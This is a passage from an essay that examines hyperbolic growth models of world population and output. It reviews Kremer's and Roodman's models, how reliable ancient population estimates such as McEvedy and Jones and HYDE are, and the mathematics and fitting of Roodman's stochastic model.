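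Even a perfect correlation would not show that people were the cause. In a Malthusian economy, population rises with technology, so a large population is also a sign of advanced technology, and existing technology may be what speeds up further invention. If ψ = 0 and φ = 4, the number of people has no effect on invention, yet B is still 1. Kremer rejects this alternative because it predicts that technology growth should have risen eightfold when technology doubled after the Second World War, and no increase close to that occurred. This is a good argument against a constant φ of 4, but φ could have been higher in the past. Kremer concedes that the historical series cannot exclude this, though he finds it implausible.

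### Regions cut off by rising seas

Kremer looked for places that developed independently, to separate the effect of population from that of time. When the ice age ended around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If all five started with similar technology and population density, the larger regions had more inventors and should have advanced faster.

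| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Density Kremer's model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | used to set the constant |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | about 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | |

Kremer argues that by 1500 the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by size. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farms, cities and calendars. Australia's people were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmania lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to size, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four regions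 still inhabited, or 1 in 120 for all five.

This is better evidence about causes than the regression, because it compares regions at the same date. But there are only five regions, and the odds assume that every other difference between them is random. Land area could matter for reasons unrelated to the number of inventors. A large landmass contains more climates, and more plants and animals worth domesticating. More than half of Australia is desert, as Kremer notes, which could explain its sparse population even if his theory were wrong. He also had to rank the regions' technology by judgement, and the density figures separate the regions less clearly, since Tasmania's range overlaps Australia's.

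Tasmania is also a problem for Kremer's model, in which technology can only improve, because its people once made bone tools and later lost the ability. He suggests adding a rate at which societies forget technology, so that very small populations could regress or die out. Some archaeologists doubt that population explains such losses at all. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) includes Tasmania among the cases for which researchers have increasingly offered demographic explanations.

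The model's numerical predictions fit less well than its ranking of the regions. Kremer chose the constant g/(1−α) to match the Old World's density in 1500, but with that value the model predicts less than a sixth of the Americas' estimated density. The constant also implies that each additional billion people raises annual growth by 3.35 percentage points, more than six times the 0.52 estimated in the regression. At that rate, the Old World's population would have been growing 1.4% a year in 1500 and would have become infinite around 1573. World population actually grew about 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century.

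Kremer acknowledges the mismatches. He suggests that the population of 10,000 BCE may have been larger than he assumed, and that sub-Saharan Africa perhaps belongs in a separate category. Together, these changes raise the predicted density of the Americas to about 0.2, which is much closer. With so few regions, though, such adjustments can make the model fit many different outcomes. The comparison supports the claim that larger connected populations tend to develop more technology, but it provides little evidence about the size of B.

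### Did new ideas drive early growth?

Garfinkel also thinks the model overstates the role of innovation before industrialisation. Drawing on a history of the Chinese economy, he attributes much of China's growth between 200 and 1800 CE to new crops, land reclamation and better markets. Early-ripening rice arrived from Champa, in present-day Vietnam, and crops from the Americas came later. Farmers drained marshes for rice paddies, terraced hills and planted American crops where rice and wheat would not grow. Better machines and farming methods seem to have mattered less.

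Roodman replies that economists count as technology anything that lets a society produce more from the same inputs, including institutions and culture as well as machines. Larger populations may try out more social arrangements, and others can copy the ones that work. Garfinkel doubts that institutions and culture improve mainly by accumulating ideas in this way.

The broad definition covers some of the Chinese examples better than others. A new variety of rice behaves much like an idea, because one region's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. The American crops also count as technology, but they reached China because ships had connected two hemispheres, which could happen only once. Reclaimed land fits worst, because the model holds land fixed and a drained marsh feeds only the people who farm it. Growth from new fields can continue for centuries without accelerating, and it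 stops when the usable land runs out. If much of early growth came from new land, the feedback between ideas and population was weaker than it is in Kremer's equations.

### The same feedback without a singularity

Ronald Lee's 1988 model, on which Kremer built, contains much the same feedback but never reaches infinity. Lee explains invention slightly differently, following the economist Ester Boserup, who argued that people adopt new methods when existing ones can no longer feed them. Kremer objects that, if so, rising incomes should have weakened the incentive to innovate, but income and innovation have risen together.

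The difference in outcome comes from the mathematics. In Lee's model, as Roodman explains, the growth rates of population and technology depend on the logarithms of their levels. If we also assume, as in Kremer's simple version, that population adjusts immediately to subsistence, Lee's equations reduce to

growth rate of p = a × ln p + c

where a and c are constants. Each doubling of population now adds a fixed amount to the growth rate. In Kremer's version, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by a fixed factor. Population in Lee's form therefore follows a double exponential.

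A rough calculation shows how much the choice of equation matters. In Kremer's data, the world had 425 million people in 1500 and grew 0.25% a year over the next century. In 1960, it had 3 billion and was growing 2.0% a year. If the growth rate follows a power law through both points, B is 1.07 and population, starting from 1960, reaches infinity in about 2006. The logarithmic equation through the same two points gives 9.7 billion people in 2006, growing at 3.1% a year.

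This one-variable logarithmic equation fits earlier history badly. With these constants, any population below about 320 million would shrink, but the world's population grew to that size from a few million. Lee's full model, with separate equations for population and technology, is more flexible. Other functions are also possible. For example, the growth rate could follow a power law at every population seen so far and level off at larger ones. In that case, even perfect historical data would not show whether a singularity lay ahead.

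## How reliable are the ancient figures?

Most countries held no census until the nineteenth century, and nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BCE or 1 CE. The figures for those dates are educated guesses, as several of the people who made them acknowledged. To be evidence of hyperbolic growth, the guesses have to be accurate enough to show growth rates rising, which is much harder than getting the levels roughly right.

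### Where the population figures come from

Researchers can estimate ancient populations from the genes of living people, archaeological remains, or general knowledge of how many people a given kind of society might have supported. In *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, Newberry (2023) compared six long-run series, all of which rest on guesswork, and concluded that neither genes nor remains can yet support an estimate of world population over many millennia.

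Many authors take their population figures for the time before farming from the ecologist Edward Deevey. In a 1960 magazine article, he gave 125,000 people for 1,000,000 BCE, 1 million for 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million for 25,000 BCE. He calculated the figure for 300,000 BCE by multiplying an inhabited area of 85 million square kilometres by 0.012 people per square kilometre. Birchenall (2007), in *Population and Technology*, points out that Deevey assumed that both area and density rose steadily, and argues that this builds accelerating growth into the series. Those two assumptions guarantee only growth, but Deevey also had to assume how fast area and density rose, so any acceleration in his figures comes from his assumptions. He later described his treatment as "not very professional".

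Kremer took all his figures for the period before 10,000 BCE from Deevey, including the hundreds of thousands of years of very slow growth in his regressions. Roodman also kept Deevey's figures because he found nothing clearly better. One alternative, a 1984 estimate of half a million people for the period before 500,000 BCE, seems to contain an arithmetic error, since its stated area and density multiply to 9.65 million.

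Most series trace their figures for the years since 10,000 BCE to the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. Newberry reports that the two based their estimates for the world before 10,000 BCE partly on the population density of modern gorillas. They told readers, jokingly, that they had "not often" just pulled their figures out of the sky.

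In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (*Journal of Economic History*, 2023), Guinnane concludes that many of McEvedy and Jones's estimates are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones give figures for Germany before the late Middle Ages and for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century, though they admit that they had almost no data for the first and "really nothing on which to base any calculations" for the second. For Burma they cite a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, but their figures start in 400 BCE.

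In the 2021 working-paper version, Guinnane infers their methods from their figures. They often seem to have started from the earliest census and worked backwards in suspiciously round steps. They have England gaining 750,000 people every fifty years from 1600 to 1700, and Austria gaining 250,000 every fifty years from 1650 to 1800. Where they knew nothing, they gave similar places the same growth rate, and 35% of countries share a single figure for growth between 1 and 1000 CE. For dates before 1500, they also tended to estimate population by deciding what kind of economy a place had and then how many people it could feed.

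Working backwards from a census can be a good method when there are estimates of births and deaths for the whole period. The historians Wrigley and Schofield had these for England and worked back from the 1841 census to 1541. Hardly anywhere else has records like that, and no country has them for the ancient world.

McEvedy and Jones preferred a low figure for 1 CE, about 170 million, partly because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they thought everyone expected. A hyperbola or any other curve fitted to their series will therefore partly reflect that choice. They probably meant "exponentially" loosely, because their figure makes the growth rate rise over time. Aiming for a strictly exponential curve, which has a constant growth rate, would have biased the series against acceleration.

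The demographer Jean-Noël Biraben dismissed their data because of this passage, but his own series is not much more reliable. He said he lacked the means and time to go through the existing documents, so he collected published figures for each country, drew a curve through them and extended it into the past. The economist Colin Clark's 1967 series is less reliable still. The demographer John Durand graded its entries from A to D, with D for figures that rest only on an assumed growth rate. Most got a D, and apart from those for China, no entry before 1750 got better than a C.

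### Why agreement between the series is weak evidence

Roodman notes that published world totals for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%. This agreement offers little reassurance, because the estimators mostly copied or adjusted each other's figures. Angus Maddison filled gaps in his own estimates with figures from McEvedy and Jones. The Dutch researchers who built HYDE, a database of past population and land use for environmental modelling, did the same and also drew on a history of world population by the demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci.

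| Series | Main source of its early figures |
|---|---|
| Durand (1977) | a summary of other people's estimates, including Clark's |
| McEvedy and Jones (1978) | estimates from decades earlier, plus their own guesses |
| Livi-Bacci (1992) | Biraben |
| Kremer (1993) | Deevey before 10,000 BCE, then McEvedy and Jones |
| Maddison (2001) | McEvedy and Jones for many places before 1500 |
| HYDE 3.2 (2017) | McEvedy and Jones, Maddison, Livi-Bacci |
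| Roodman (2020) | Deevey before 10,000 BCE, then McEvedy and Jones |

Some economists have defended McEvedy and Jones by citing a US Census Bureau page that lists their totals beside earlier ones. Guinnane replies that the Bureau only noted that the totals were similar, and that McEvedy and Jones themselves attribute the similarity largely to how they built their figures.

Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE back through the citations. As far as he could tell, they all derive from "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier. If he is right, Kremer's data points for more than nine thousand years amount to one person's guess about how population grew, and a statistical test that treats them as separate observations will greatly understate the uncertainty.

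The makers of HYDE are unusual in publishing error ranges. Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene*, give these:

| Year | HYDE estimate | Error range | In people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4.4 million | ±100% | almost none to 8.9 million |
| 1 CE | 232 million | ±75% | 58 to 406 million |
| 1700 | 592 million | ±25% | 444 to 740 million |
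| 1900 | 1,643 million | ±5% | 1,561 to 1,725 million |

(The authors also give 95% for 10,000 BCE, but their range in numbers of people matches 100%.) They based these ranges partly on the spread of published figures and partly on their own judgement, and they attach no probability to them, so the ranges are not confidence intervals. They add a second band twice as wide, which for 1 CE would include a population of zero if taken literally.

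Roodman used these ranges to give ancient observations about a third of the weight of modern ones in his statistical model. This is sensible if the errors are random, but it doesn't help if the figures are all too high or all too low, as they may be when one author's guess has spread through the literature.

Newberry calls HYDE essentially identical to McEvedy and Jones apart from its modern figures and some regional additions. That overstates the match for 1 CE, when HYDE's figure is more than a third higher. This difference is enough to change the estimated history of growth, even though it may look small given such wide error ranges.

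### How one number can remove the acceleration

Roodman's series has 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 168 million in 1 CE and 438 million in 1500. By the same calculation as for GWP in the first section, the average growth rates are:

ln(168 / 4) / 10,000 = 0.037% a year

ln(438 / 168) / 1,499 = 0.064% a year

So growth seems to have sped up by about 70%. But if the true population in 1 CE were 1.5 times this estimate, or 252 million, the first rate would rise to 0.041%, the second would fall to 0.037%, and the acceleration would vanish. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out this sensitivity in a comment under Garfinkel's post, adding that the real errors could easily be much larger.

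The table below repeats the calculation with different populations for 1 CE, keeping the other two dates fixed. The last column gives the scale exponent B, calculated as in the first section's rough estimate.

| Population in 1 CE (millions) | Where the figure comes from | Growth, 10,000 BCE–1 CE | Growth, 1–1500 CE | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | bottom of HYDE's range | 0.027% | 0.135% | 0.7 |
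| 168 | Roodman's series | 0.037% | 0.064% | 0.2 |
| 232 | HYDE's estimate | 0.041% | 0.042% | 0.0 |
| 252 | Roodman's figure times 1.5 | 0.041% | 0.037% | −0.1 |
| 330 | highest published figure HYDE cites | 0.044% | 0.019% | −0.4 |
| 406 | top of HYDE's range | 0.046% | 0.005% | −0.9 |

Growth is constant if the world had about 237 million people in 1 CE, almost the same as HYDE's best estimate. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues found published figures from 170 to 330 million, so 252 million is an ordinary estimate, and most of the hyperbolic fits use the lowest, 170 million. If the second interval is extended to 1700, when there were about 603 million people, the acceleration depends somewhat less on the figure for 1 CE. It still disappears if the population in 1 CE was 291 million, which is within the published range.

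An error in the population estimate for 1 CE matters so much because the interval after it is short. Multiplying a population by 1.5 changes its logarithm by 0.41. Over 10,000 years, that changes the annual growth rate by only 0.004 percentage points, but over 1,500 years it changes it by 0.027, nearly half of the measured rate. The large uncertainty about 10,000 BCE matters less. If there were 8 million people then instead of 4 million, the growth rate over the first interval would fall only from 0.037% to 0.030%.

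The figure for 5000 BCE is just as uncertain. Kremer's series has 5 million people then, barely more than in 10,000 BCE, so growth rises from 0.0045% a year over the first five thousand years to 0.07% over the next five thousand, a factor of about 16. HYDE has 19 million, and with its figures growth rises only from 0.029% to 0.050%, then falls to 0.033% between 1 and 1000 CE. So the growth rate for 10,000 to 5000 BCE, the single observation that drove Garfinkel's weighted regression, depends on which guess you use for 5000 BCE.

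Garfinkel's regression on data up to 1700 gave a B between roughly −0.2 and 0.5, which is compatible with constant growth and just barely compatible with a value near Roodman's 0.55. He puts little weight on the result because the interval accounts for random variation in growth but not for errors in the population figures. Christiano provisionally accepted that the figure for 1 CE is too noisy to support any inference about growth rates. He still thinks continuous acceleration is the better default, for reasons that do not depend on this period.

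### Output estimates add a second guess

The income figures used to convert early population into GWP hardly vary. Roodman uses the subsistence figure of $400 a year for 10,000 BCE and earlier. From 1 CE he builds on Maddison's estimates, which put average income at $467 in 1 CE, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500, all in 1990 dollars.

On these figures, average income rose by a factor of 1.4 in 11,500 years, while population rose about 110-fold. Population growth therefore accounts for about 93% of the growth in output, measured in logarithms. The whole rise in income is smaller than the factor-of-1.5 error in a single population figure. GWP in this period is roughly proportional to population, so a hyperbolic fit to early GWP adds almost no evidence to a fit to early population.

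Maddison gives income for only a few early dates. Roodman filled the gaps by assuming that income rises and falls with population, an assumption he admits can fail in the short run. In his series, average income falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, but historians think the Black Death made surviving Europeans richer because it left fewer workers for the same land.

In a 2009 review, the economic historian Gregory Clark dismissed all of Maddison's numbers for the years before 1820 as fictions. According to Guinnane, Clark also called McEvedy and Jones's figures for that period "largely a work of imagination". Maddison did improve on their *Atlas* where he could. By Guinnane's count, he changed 23% of its country figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500. He doubled the figure for Peru in 1000 and raised the one for the future United States in 1500 by 125%. The figures he left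 unchanged may well contain errors of that size.

Maddison died in 2010, and colleagues have continued his work. The latest release, from the Maddison Project (2023), covers 169 countries from 1 CE to 2022. Our World in Data still uses it in *GDP per capita* (2024) and expects no update until April 2027. In *Maddison‐style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, Bolt and van Zanden (2025) examine in detail how the choice of benchmark year can introduce error. Researchers compare incomes between countries using prices from the benchmark year, then estimate earlier incomes from each country's own growth rates. Changing the benchmark year can therefore change estimated incomes centuries earlier.

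The new release doesn't settle much about ancient growth because it starts in 1 CE. Newberry also found no reliable way to add its regions up to a world total, because they seem to leave gaps that change over time. He therefore prefers Bradford DeLong's older series, which covers a million years and which several authors discussed earlier used. Roodman rejects that series.

DeLong's 1998 method starts from Malthus's idea that people have more children when they are better off, which would make fast population growth a sign of high income. DeLong found that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. He then applied this relationship to Kremer's population growth rates back to 1,000,000 BCE.

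Roodman's main objection is that DeLong measured the relationship while the world was escaping from Malthusian conditions and then applied it to the long period when those conditions held. He also found problems with the execution. Some of the data points in DeLong's regression were themselves filled in by estimation. DeLong smoothed ancient growth rates by averaging three neighbouring intervals without regard to their length, so that the 13 years from 1 to 14 CE count as much as the two centuries before them. And his method did badly against the figures that Maddison later published. It has income rising from $404 in 1 CE to $494 in 1000 and only to $512 by 1500, while Maddison has a slight fall followed by a clear rise. (Given what Clark thinks of Maddison's figures, this last objection is perhaps the weakest.)

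DeLong also published a version that adds an extra fourfold rise in output between 1800 and 2000, because ordinary statistics miss many improvements in the quality and variety of goods. Roodman drops this adjustment too, as does Newberry's preferred version. Goods also improved between 800 and 1800, so adding the gains only after 1800 exaggerates the acceleration.

DeLong's series is also nearly useless for testing Kremer's model. Its formula sets ancient income at a fixed base plus an amount proportional to population growth, so all of the variation in ancient income comes from population growth. A test of whether population growth depends on output would therefore partly compare population growth with itself. Roodman's $400 figure cannot test the model either, because it assumes the subsistence income that the model predicts.

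McEvedy and Jones inferred many populations from the kind of economy they thought a place had. Economists then multiplied those populations by an assumed income to estimate the size of the economy, which makes the reasoning circular.

### Is there any independent evidence?

Genetic evidence does not depend on guesses about ancient populations. Mutations arise more often in large populations, and a population crash wipes out much of the existing genetic variety. Geneticists can estimate when the mutations in living people arose and infer from this when the number of ancestors grew or shrank. One study that Newberry cites found that populations grew about five times as fast after the invention of agriculture as in earlier expansions of hunter-gatherers. Skeletons also suggest that birth rates rose sharply at that time, although a rise in deaths could have offset this.

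Genetic data are much worse for estimating total population. They reveal the size of the breeding population that left descendants, which can be far smaller than the number of people alive. Birchenall adds that current methods cannot cleanly separate a population's size from its age. His preliminary paper uses genetic diversity to argue that sub-Saharan Africa had the largest or oldest population before farming but took up farming late. This counts against the idea that more people produce faster innovation only if the population was larger, not just older.

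Radiocarbon dates offer a more detailed record. Archaeologists date charcoal, seeds and bones from many sites and count how many dates fall into each century, assuming that more people leave more remains. Garfinkel considered several regional series. They show bursts of rapid growth, which the archaeologists typically link to the start of intensive farming, followed by long stretches of flat or falling population. Over the few thousand years that contain a burst, average growth was about as fast as in the usual estimates for 1 to 1500 CE. If those series are right, earlier populations had sometimes grown as fast as those of the first millennium CE, and the apparent acceleration before then could be an artifact of averaging.

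Christiano expects that closer study would show the radiocarbon counts to be a poor guide to changes in growth when people are also changing how they live and what they make, though he says he hasn't studied the methods in depth. Farmers who settle down leave houses, storage pits and hearths in one place, so a switch to farming could look like a population boom even if the number of people stayed the same. Garfinkel gives about a one-third chance that the counts are useless for judging whether growth was hyperbolic.

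Decay is another problem, because older remains have had longer to disappear. If 4% of the surviving material vanished every century, a constant population would appear to have grown by 0.04% a year, about as fast as the world's population is supposed to have grown between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE. Archaeologists correct for such losses, but a small mistake in the correction would be as large as the growth they are trying to measure.

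China has the best written record. Han officials counted nearly 60 million people in 2 CE, more than a third of McEvedy and Jones's total for the whole world. The counts need careful handling because officials made them for tax purposes and households had good reasons to avoid them. Ming officials also counted about 60 million in 1393, and historians believe they missed many people. Christiano considers the Chinese series the only one likely to be informative on its own. He thinks continuous acceleration fits it well enough if you average over time and allow for noise. Garfinkel, however, finds the better-grounded data at least weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth.

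The Han count allows a rough test of hyperbolic growth. With B = 1, a smooth hyperbolic curve from 4 million people in 10,000 BCE to 438 million in 1500 passes through only 29 million in 1 CE, about half of what officials counted in China alone. With B = 0.55, it passes through 77 million, which is still too low because the Roman Empire had at least another 40 million. Starting from HYDE's upper limit of 8.9 million raises these 1 CE figures to about 60 million and 126 million. A smooth, strictly hyperbolic curve over the farming era is therefore very hard to reconcile with the evidence, and even B = 0.55 needs a large early population or favorable random shocks.

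Recent studies have mostly reprocessed the old estimates. Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska (2024), in *Verhulst Equation and the Universal Pattern for the Global Population Growth*, note that figures for the same date can differ by as much as 100%, then combine several series and smooth them into 193 points. In the smoothed data, growth becomes 4.6 times as fast around 4700 BCE. When Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues repeated the exercise for the study described in the first section, a very similar jump appeared around 5500 BCE. Because the date moved by 800 years between two versions of the same data set, the jump is not reliable evidence about the Stone Age. Smoothing also makes the data look more precise than they are, because it adds no information to the original guesses.

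HYDE's makers released version 3.5 in June 2025 as *HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget (2025)*. According to the Copernicus Land Change Lab's *HYDE project* page, this version uses radiocarbon dates for the start of farming in Eurasia and revises African populations for 1850 to 1950, with a paper still in preparation. Better dates for farming should improve the maps of early land use, but they won't show how many people were alive in 1 CE.

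### What survives errors of this size

The acceleration in population growth after 1700 is real, because it appears even if we choose the errors in the figures to hide it. If there were only 10,000 people in 10,000 BCE and the population in 1700 was at the top of HYDE's range, growth between those dates averaged about 0.1% a year, more than twice the usual estimate. With the same high figure for 1700 and the lowest one for 1900, growth from 1700 to 1900 still averaged 0.37% a year. In the twentieth century, for which the figures are good, it averaged about 1.3%.

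A similar argument works for the start of farming. Even if only two people had been alive in 200,000 BCE, reaching 8.9 million by 10,000 BCE would have required average growth of only 0.008% a year. Between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, growth averaged at least 0.019% a year, based on the ends of HYDE's ranges that give the slowest growth. Hunter-gatherer populations probably had booms and crashes that don't show up in the long-run average, but they cannot have sustained the farming era's growth rate for long.

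The data cannot show whether growth was accelerating during the farming era, between about 10,000 BCE and 1500 CE. Growth may have sped up, stayed constant or slowed down, depending on the figure used for 1 CE. Birchenall found that the hyperbolic pattern in the usual population estimates is highly sensitive to leaving out the modern data points, as you would expect if those points supply most of the evidence for it. The first ten thousand years of the series therefore add little to the case for a single accelerating trend.

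## How does a stochastic hyperbolic model work?

A smooth curve would describe history poorly even if the ancient figures were perfect, because plagues and inventions change the course of later growth. A stochastic model includes such random events in its equation and gives a range of possible outcomes for each date, with probabilities. Roodman built one for GWP in a paper dated June 2020 and posted on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026.

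### Why a regression with errors is not enough

A regression like Kremer's adds one random error to its prediction for each interval, which leaves out how a shock early in the interval affects growth later in it. As a result, its model of ten-year growth is inconsistent with its model of five-year growth.

Suppose, for example, that output is 100, that we expect it to grow 10% over five years, and that expected growth rises in proportion to output (B = 1). In each five-year period, a coin toss raises or lowers growth by 20 percentage points. After a lucky first period, output is 130 and expected growth for the next period is 13%. After an unlucky one, output is 90 and expected growth is 9%. After the second toss, total growth over the decade is equally likely to be 73%, 21%, 16% or −20%.

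A regression on ten-year data would instead add an error with the same spread at every level of output. In the example, though, a higher starting level would spread the four results further apart. The results are also lopsided, with the best 50 points above the average and the worst 42 below it, because good luck speeds up later growth. Roodman suspects that the regressions therefore make extreme outcomes look rarer than they are. His data intervals range from 5,000 years down to nine, but equal intervals would not solve the problem, because shocks would still occur within each one.

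The solution is to make the steps infinitely short. In the mid-twentieth century, the mathematician Kiyosi Itô worked out how to do calculus with a random shock at every instant, and economists later used his methods to price stock options. The methods build on the Wiener process, W, a continuous random walk whose variance grows in proportion to time. This removes the contradiction, because two five-year stretches of the process add up to exactly one ten-year stretch.

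### The equation

Roodman's equation for output is

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

Here dY is the change in output over an instant dt, and dW is the change in the random walk. The term with s represents reinvestment and, on its own, is the hyperbolic equation from the first section. A higher s means that people reinvest more of their output, or that each unit they reinvest raises future output more. The scale exponent B again determines how strongly growth depends on size.

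The constant δ (delta) adds the same growth rate at every size. It can be positive, but a negative value represents depreciation, as buildings decay and people forget skills. σ (sigma) sets the size of the shocks. If s is zero, growth has no tendency to speed up, so a statistician can test exponential growth as a special case of the same equation.

Depreciation creates a threshold for output. Suppose there are no shocks, B is 0.5, s is 0.0002, δ is −0.0004 and we measure output in billions of dollars. Reinvestment then balances depreciation at $4 billion. An economy that starts at $3 billion slowly shrinks toward zero, while one that starts at $5 billion eventually explodes. With shocks, either economy could shrink toward zero or explode, but the larger one is more likely to explode.

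### Turning infinity into zero

The substitution that solved the hyperbolic equation in the first section works here too. Let X = Y^(−B), which reaches zero when output becomes infinite. With B = 0.5, an output of 100 gives an X of 0.1, and an output of 10,000 gives 0.01. Itô's rules then turn the equation for Y into

dX = (bX + c) dt + √(2aX) dW

with

a = σ²B²/2

b = −Bδ

c = −Bs + σ²B(B+1)/2

The −Bs term in c is the steady fall described in the first section. The rest of c comes from the shocks. Because Y^(−B) is convex, a fall in output raises X by more than an equal rise lowers it, so the shocks push X up on average.

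The mathematician William Feller solved this equation for X in 1951. Economists know it as the Cox-Ingersoll-Ross model, after a 1985 paper that used it for interest rates. In that model the constants pull the interest rate back up when it gets close to zero, but in the growth model c is usually negative and pushes X towards zero.

Roodman put the square root in the equation for output so that the shocks to X would be proportional to √X, as Feller's solution requires. That solution gives an exact formula for the probability of every level of output at any later date, starting from any level today. Most stochastic equations have no known formula of this kind, so researchers have to simulate them. The link to Feller's process also guarantees that the equation has a unique solution, which standard theorems don't ensure for a stochastic equation with growth this explosive.

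The probability of an explosion by a given date also has an exact formula. It is simplest when δ is zero. The time until the explosion is then

T = X₀ / (a × G)

where X₀ is the starting value of X and G is a random number from a gamma distribution, which is always positive and here averages 1 − c/a. To see what this means, take B = 0.5, s = 0.00015 and σ = 0.005, which are illustrative round numbers. G then averages 22, and the formula gives these waiting times:

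| Starting output | 5% of histories have exploded after | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.6 billion | 8,400 years | 11,700 years | 17,000 years |
| $10,000 billion | 106 years | 148 years | 215 years |

For an economy that starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, the middle 90% of explosion dates run from about 1600 BCE to 7000 CE. For one that starts at $10,000 billion, they span only about a century. The relative uncertainty is the same, since all the waiting times have shrunk by the same factor of 79. *Deterministic versus stochastic aspects of superexponential population growth models* (Grosjean and Huillet, 2016) studies this kind of self-similarity for an equation identical to Roodman's without depreciation. A model of this type will therefore always give a fairly precise date once output is large, even if chance had a huge influence on how long output took to reach that level.

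### What can happen at infinity?

The equation doesn't always determine what happens after X reaches zero. If zero is an absorbing boundary, X stays there, so output becomes infinite and stays infinite. If it is a reflecting boundary, X immediately rises again, and the probability that output is infinite on any given date is zero.

Absorption and reflection at X = 0 make more historical sense when B is negative, because X = 0 then means zero output. Absorption would be a permanent collapse of civilisation, and reflection would be a collapse followed by recovery. When B is positive, X = 0 means infinite output, and it is hard to picture an economy reflecting off infinity.

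Roodman found separate formulas for the two cases in the literature but no account that covered both, and he compares them to Clark Kent and Superman, who never appear together. With positive B, the possibilities depend on how strong reinvestment is compared with the shocks:

| Strength of reinvestment | What happens |
|---|---|
| s is at most σ²/2 | Output never becomes infinite |
| s is between σ²/2 and (1+B)σ²/2 | Output can become infinite, and the boundary may be absorbing or reflecting |
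| s is at least (1+B)σ²/2 | Output can become infinite, and it stays infinite |

So a positive B is not enough for a singularity once there are shocks. Grosjean and Huillet also find that an explosion requires reinvestment above a positive threshold. This is because a percentage gain does not fully offset an equal percentage loss. An economy that shrinks by 50% and then grows by 50% ends up 25% smaller than it started. At high levels of output, typical growth is therefore roughly (s − σ²/2) × Y^B, which is positive only if s is above σ²/2. The illustrative numbers above easily meet this condition, since σ²/2 is only a twelfth of s.

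### One simulated history

A computer simulates a history in small steps, adding the expected growth and a random shock at each step. With the same illustrative numbers, a history that begins at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE has expected growth of 0.02% in its first year, while a typical shock is about 0.6%, so nobody alive at the time could notice the trend. Over a thousand years, the trend and the typical net effect of the shocks each change output by a little under 20%.

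Suppose that in this history, good luck raises output to $2.3 billion by 9000 BCE. If output had stayed flat instead, the median explosion date would now be about 1,900 years later. Thousands of years later, output reaches $100 billion. Over the next century, perhaps because of a plague, it falls by 16% when it would normally have grown by about 15%. This delays the median explosion date by more than 200 years. By the time output reaches $10,000 billion, expected growth is 1.5% a year, and the explosion is probably less than two centuries away.

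Each shock therefore permanently changes the expected date of the singularity, which the earlier fits of levels against time did not allow.

Roodman plotted twenty simulated histories from his fitted model. One explodes by 3000 BCE, and others haven't exploded by 5000 CE. He calls declines in the simulated histories "statistical Black Deaths" and imagines that somebody invented the wheel a thousand years sooner in the history that exploded early.

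### Fitting the model and testing the method

Roodman fitted the equation by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the observed data as probable as possible. For each observation, the exact formula gives the probability density of that level of output, given the previous observation and the number of years between them. The product of these densities is the likelihood of the whole series, and a computer searches for the values that maximise it. (The formula contains an infinite sum, but a few million terms are usually enough.) He tried absorbing and reflecting boundaries and kept whichever fitted better.

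The method assumes that future output depends only on current output, not on how the economy got there. Yearly data may violate this assumption, because recessions are often followed by recoveries. Roodman therefore prefers to use one observation per decade after 1950.

He checked the method with a Monte Carlo test, which measures how well a method recovers known constants from artificial data. He simulated 10,000 histories with a true B of 0.552, the value he had fitted to GWP since 10,000 BCE. Each history began with output at $1.6 billion and ended when output reached $100 trillion or 25,000 years had passed. He took 36 observations from each, spaced in the same proportions as the real ones, and estimated B by his own method and by nonlinear least squares, the kind of regression Kremer used.

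| | Nonlinear least squares | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the estimates of B (standard deviation) | 0.136 | 0.05 |
| Average error | +0.019 | −0.0008 |
| Attempts that produced an estimate | 98.8% | 97.1% |

The new method is more precise. Least squares would need roughly seven times as many observations to match it, assuming the spread of its estimates shrinks as usual with the square root of the number of observations. Both methods are close to right on average, so the main weakness of least squares here is noise.

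However, the test favored the new method. The simulated histories followed exactly the equation that the method assumes, and Roodman points out that maximum likelihood is known to be efficient in that situation. He also left out histories in which output ended lower than it began, because both methods tend to fail on them. (In his footnote on this, he reports generating 1,222 histories and keeping 1,000, which doesn't match the 10,000 in the main text.) The test shows how precisely we could estimate B if the model were true and the data were good, but not whether either condition holds.

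### The price of an exact solution

To get the exact formula, Roodman had to tie the size of the shocks to B. As a share of output, reinvestment adds s × Y^B a year, while a typical yearly shock is σ × Y^(B/2). When growth from reinvestment becomes a hundred times as fast, shocks must become ten times as large. We would expect this if growth came in many small, independent bursts, but real economies may not behave this way. Roodman acknowledges that the restriction may make the model overstate or understate how random economic history has been.

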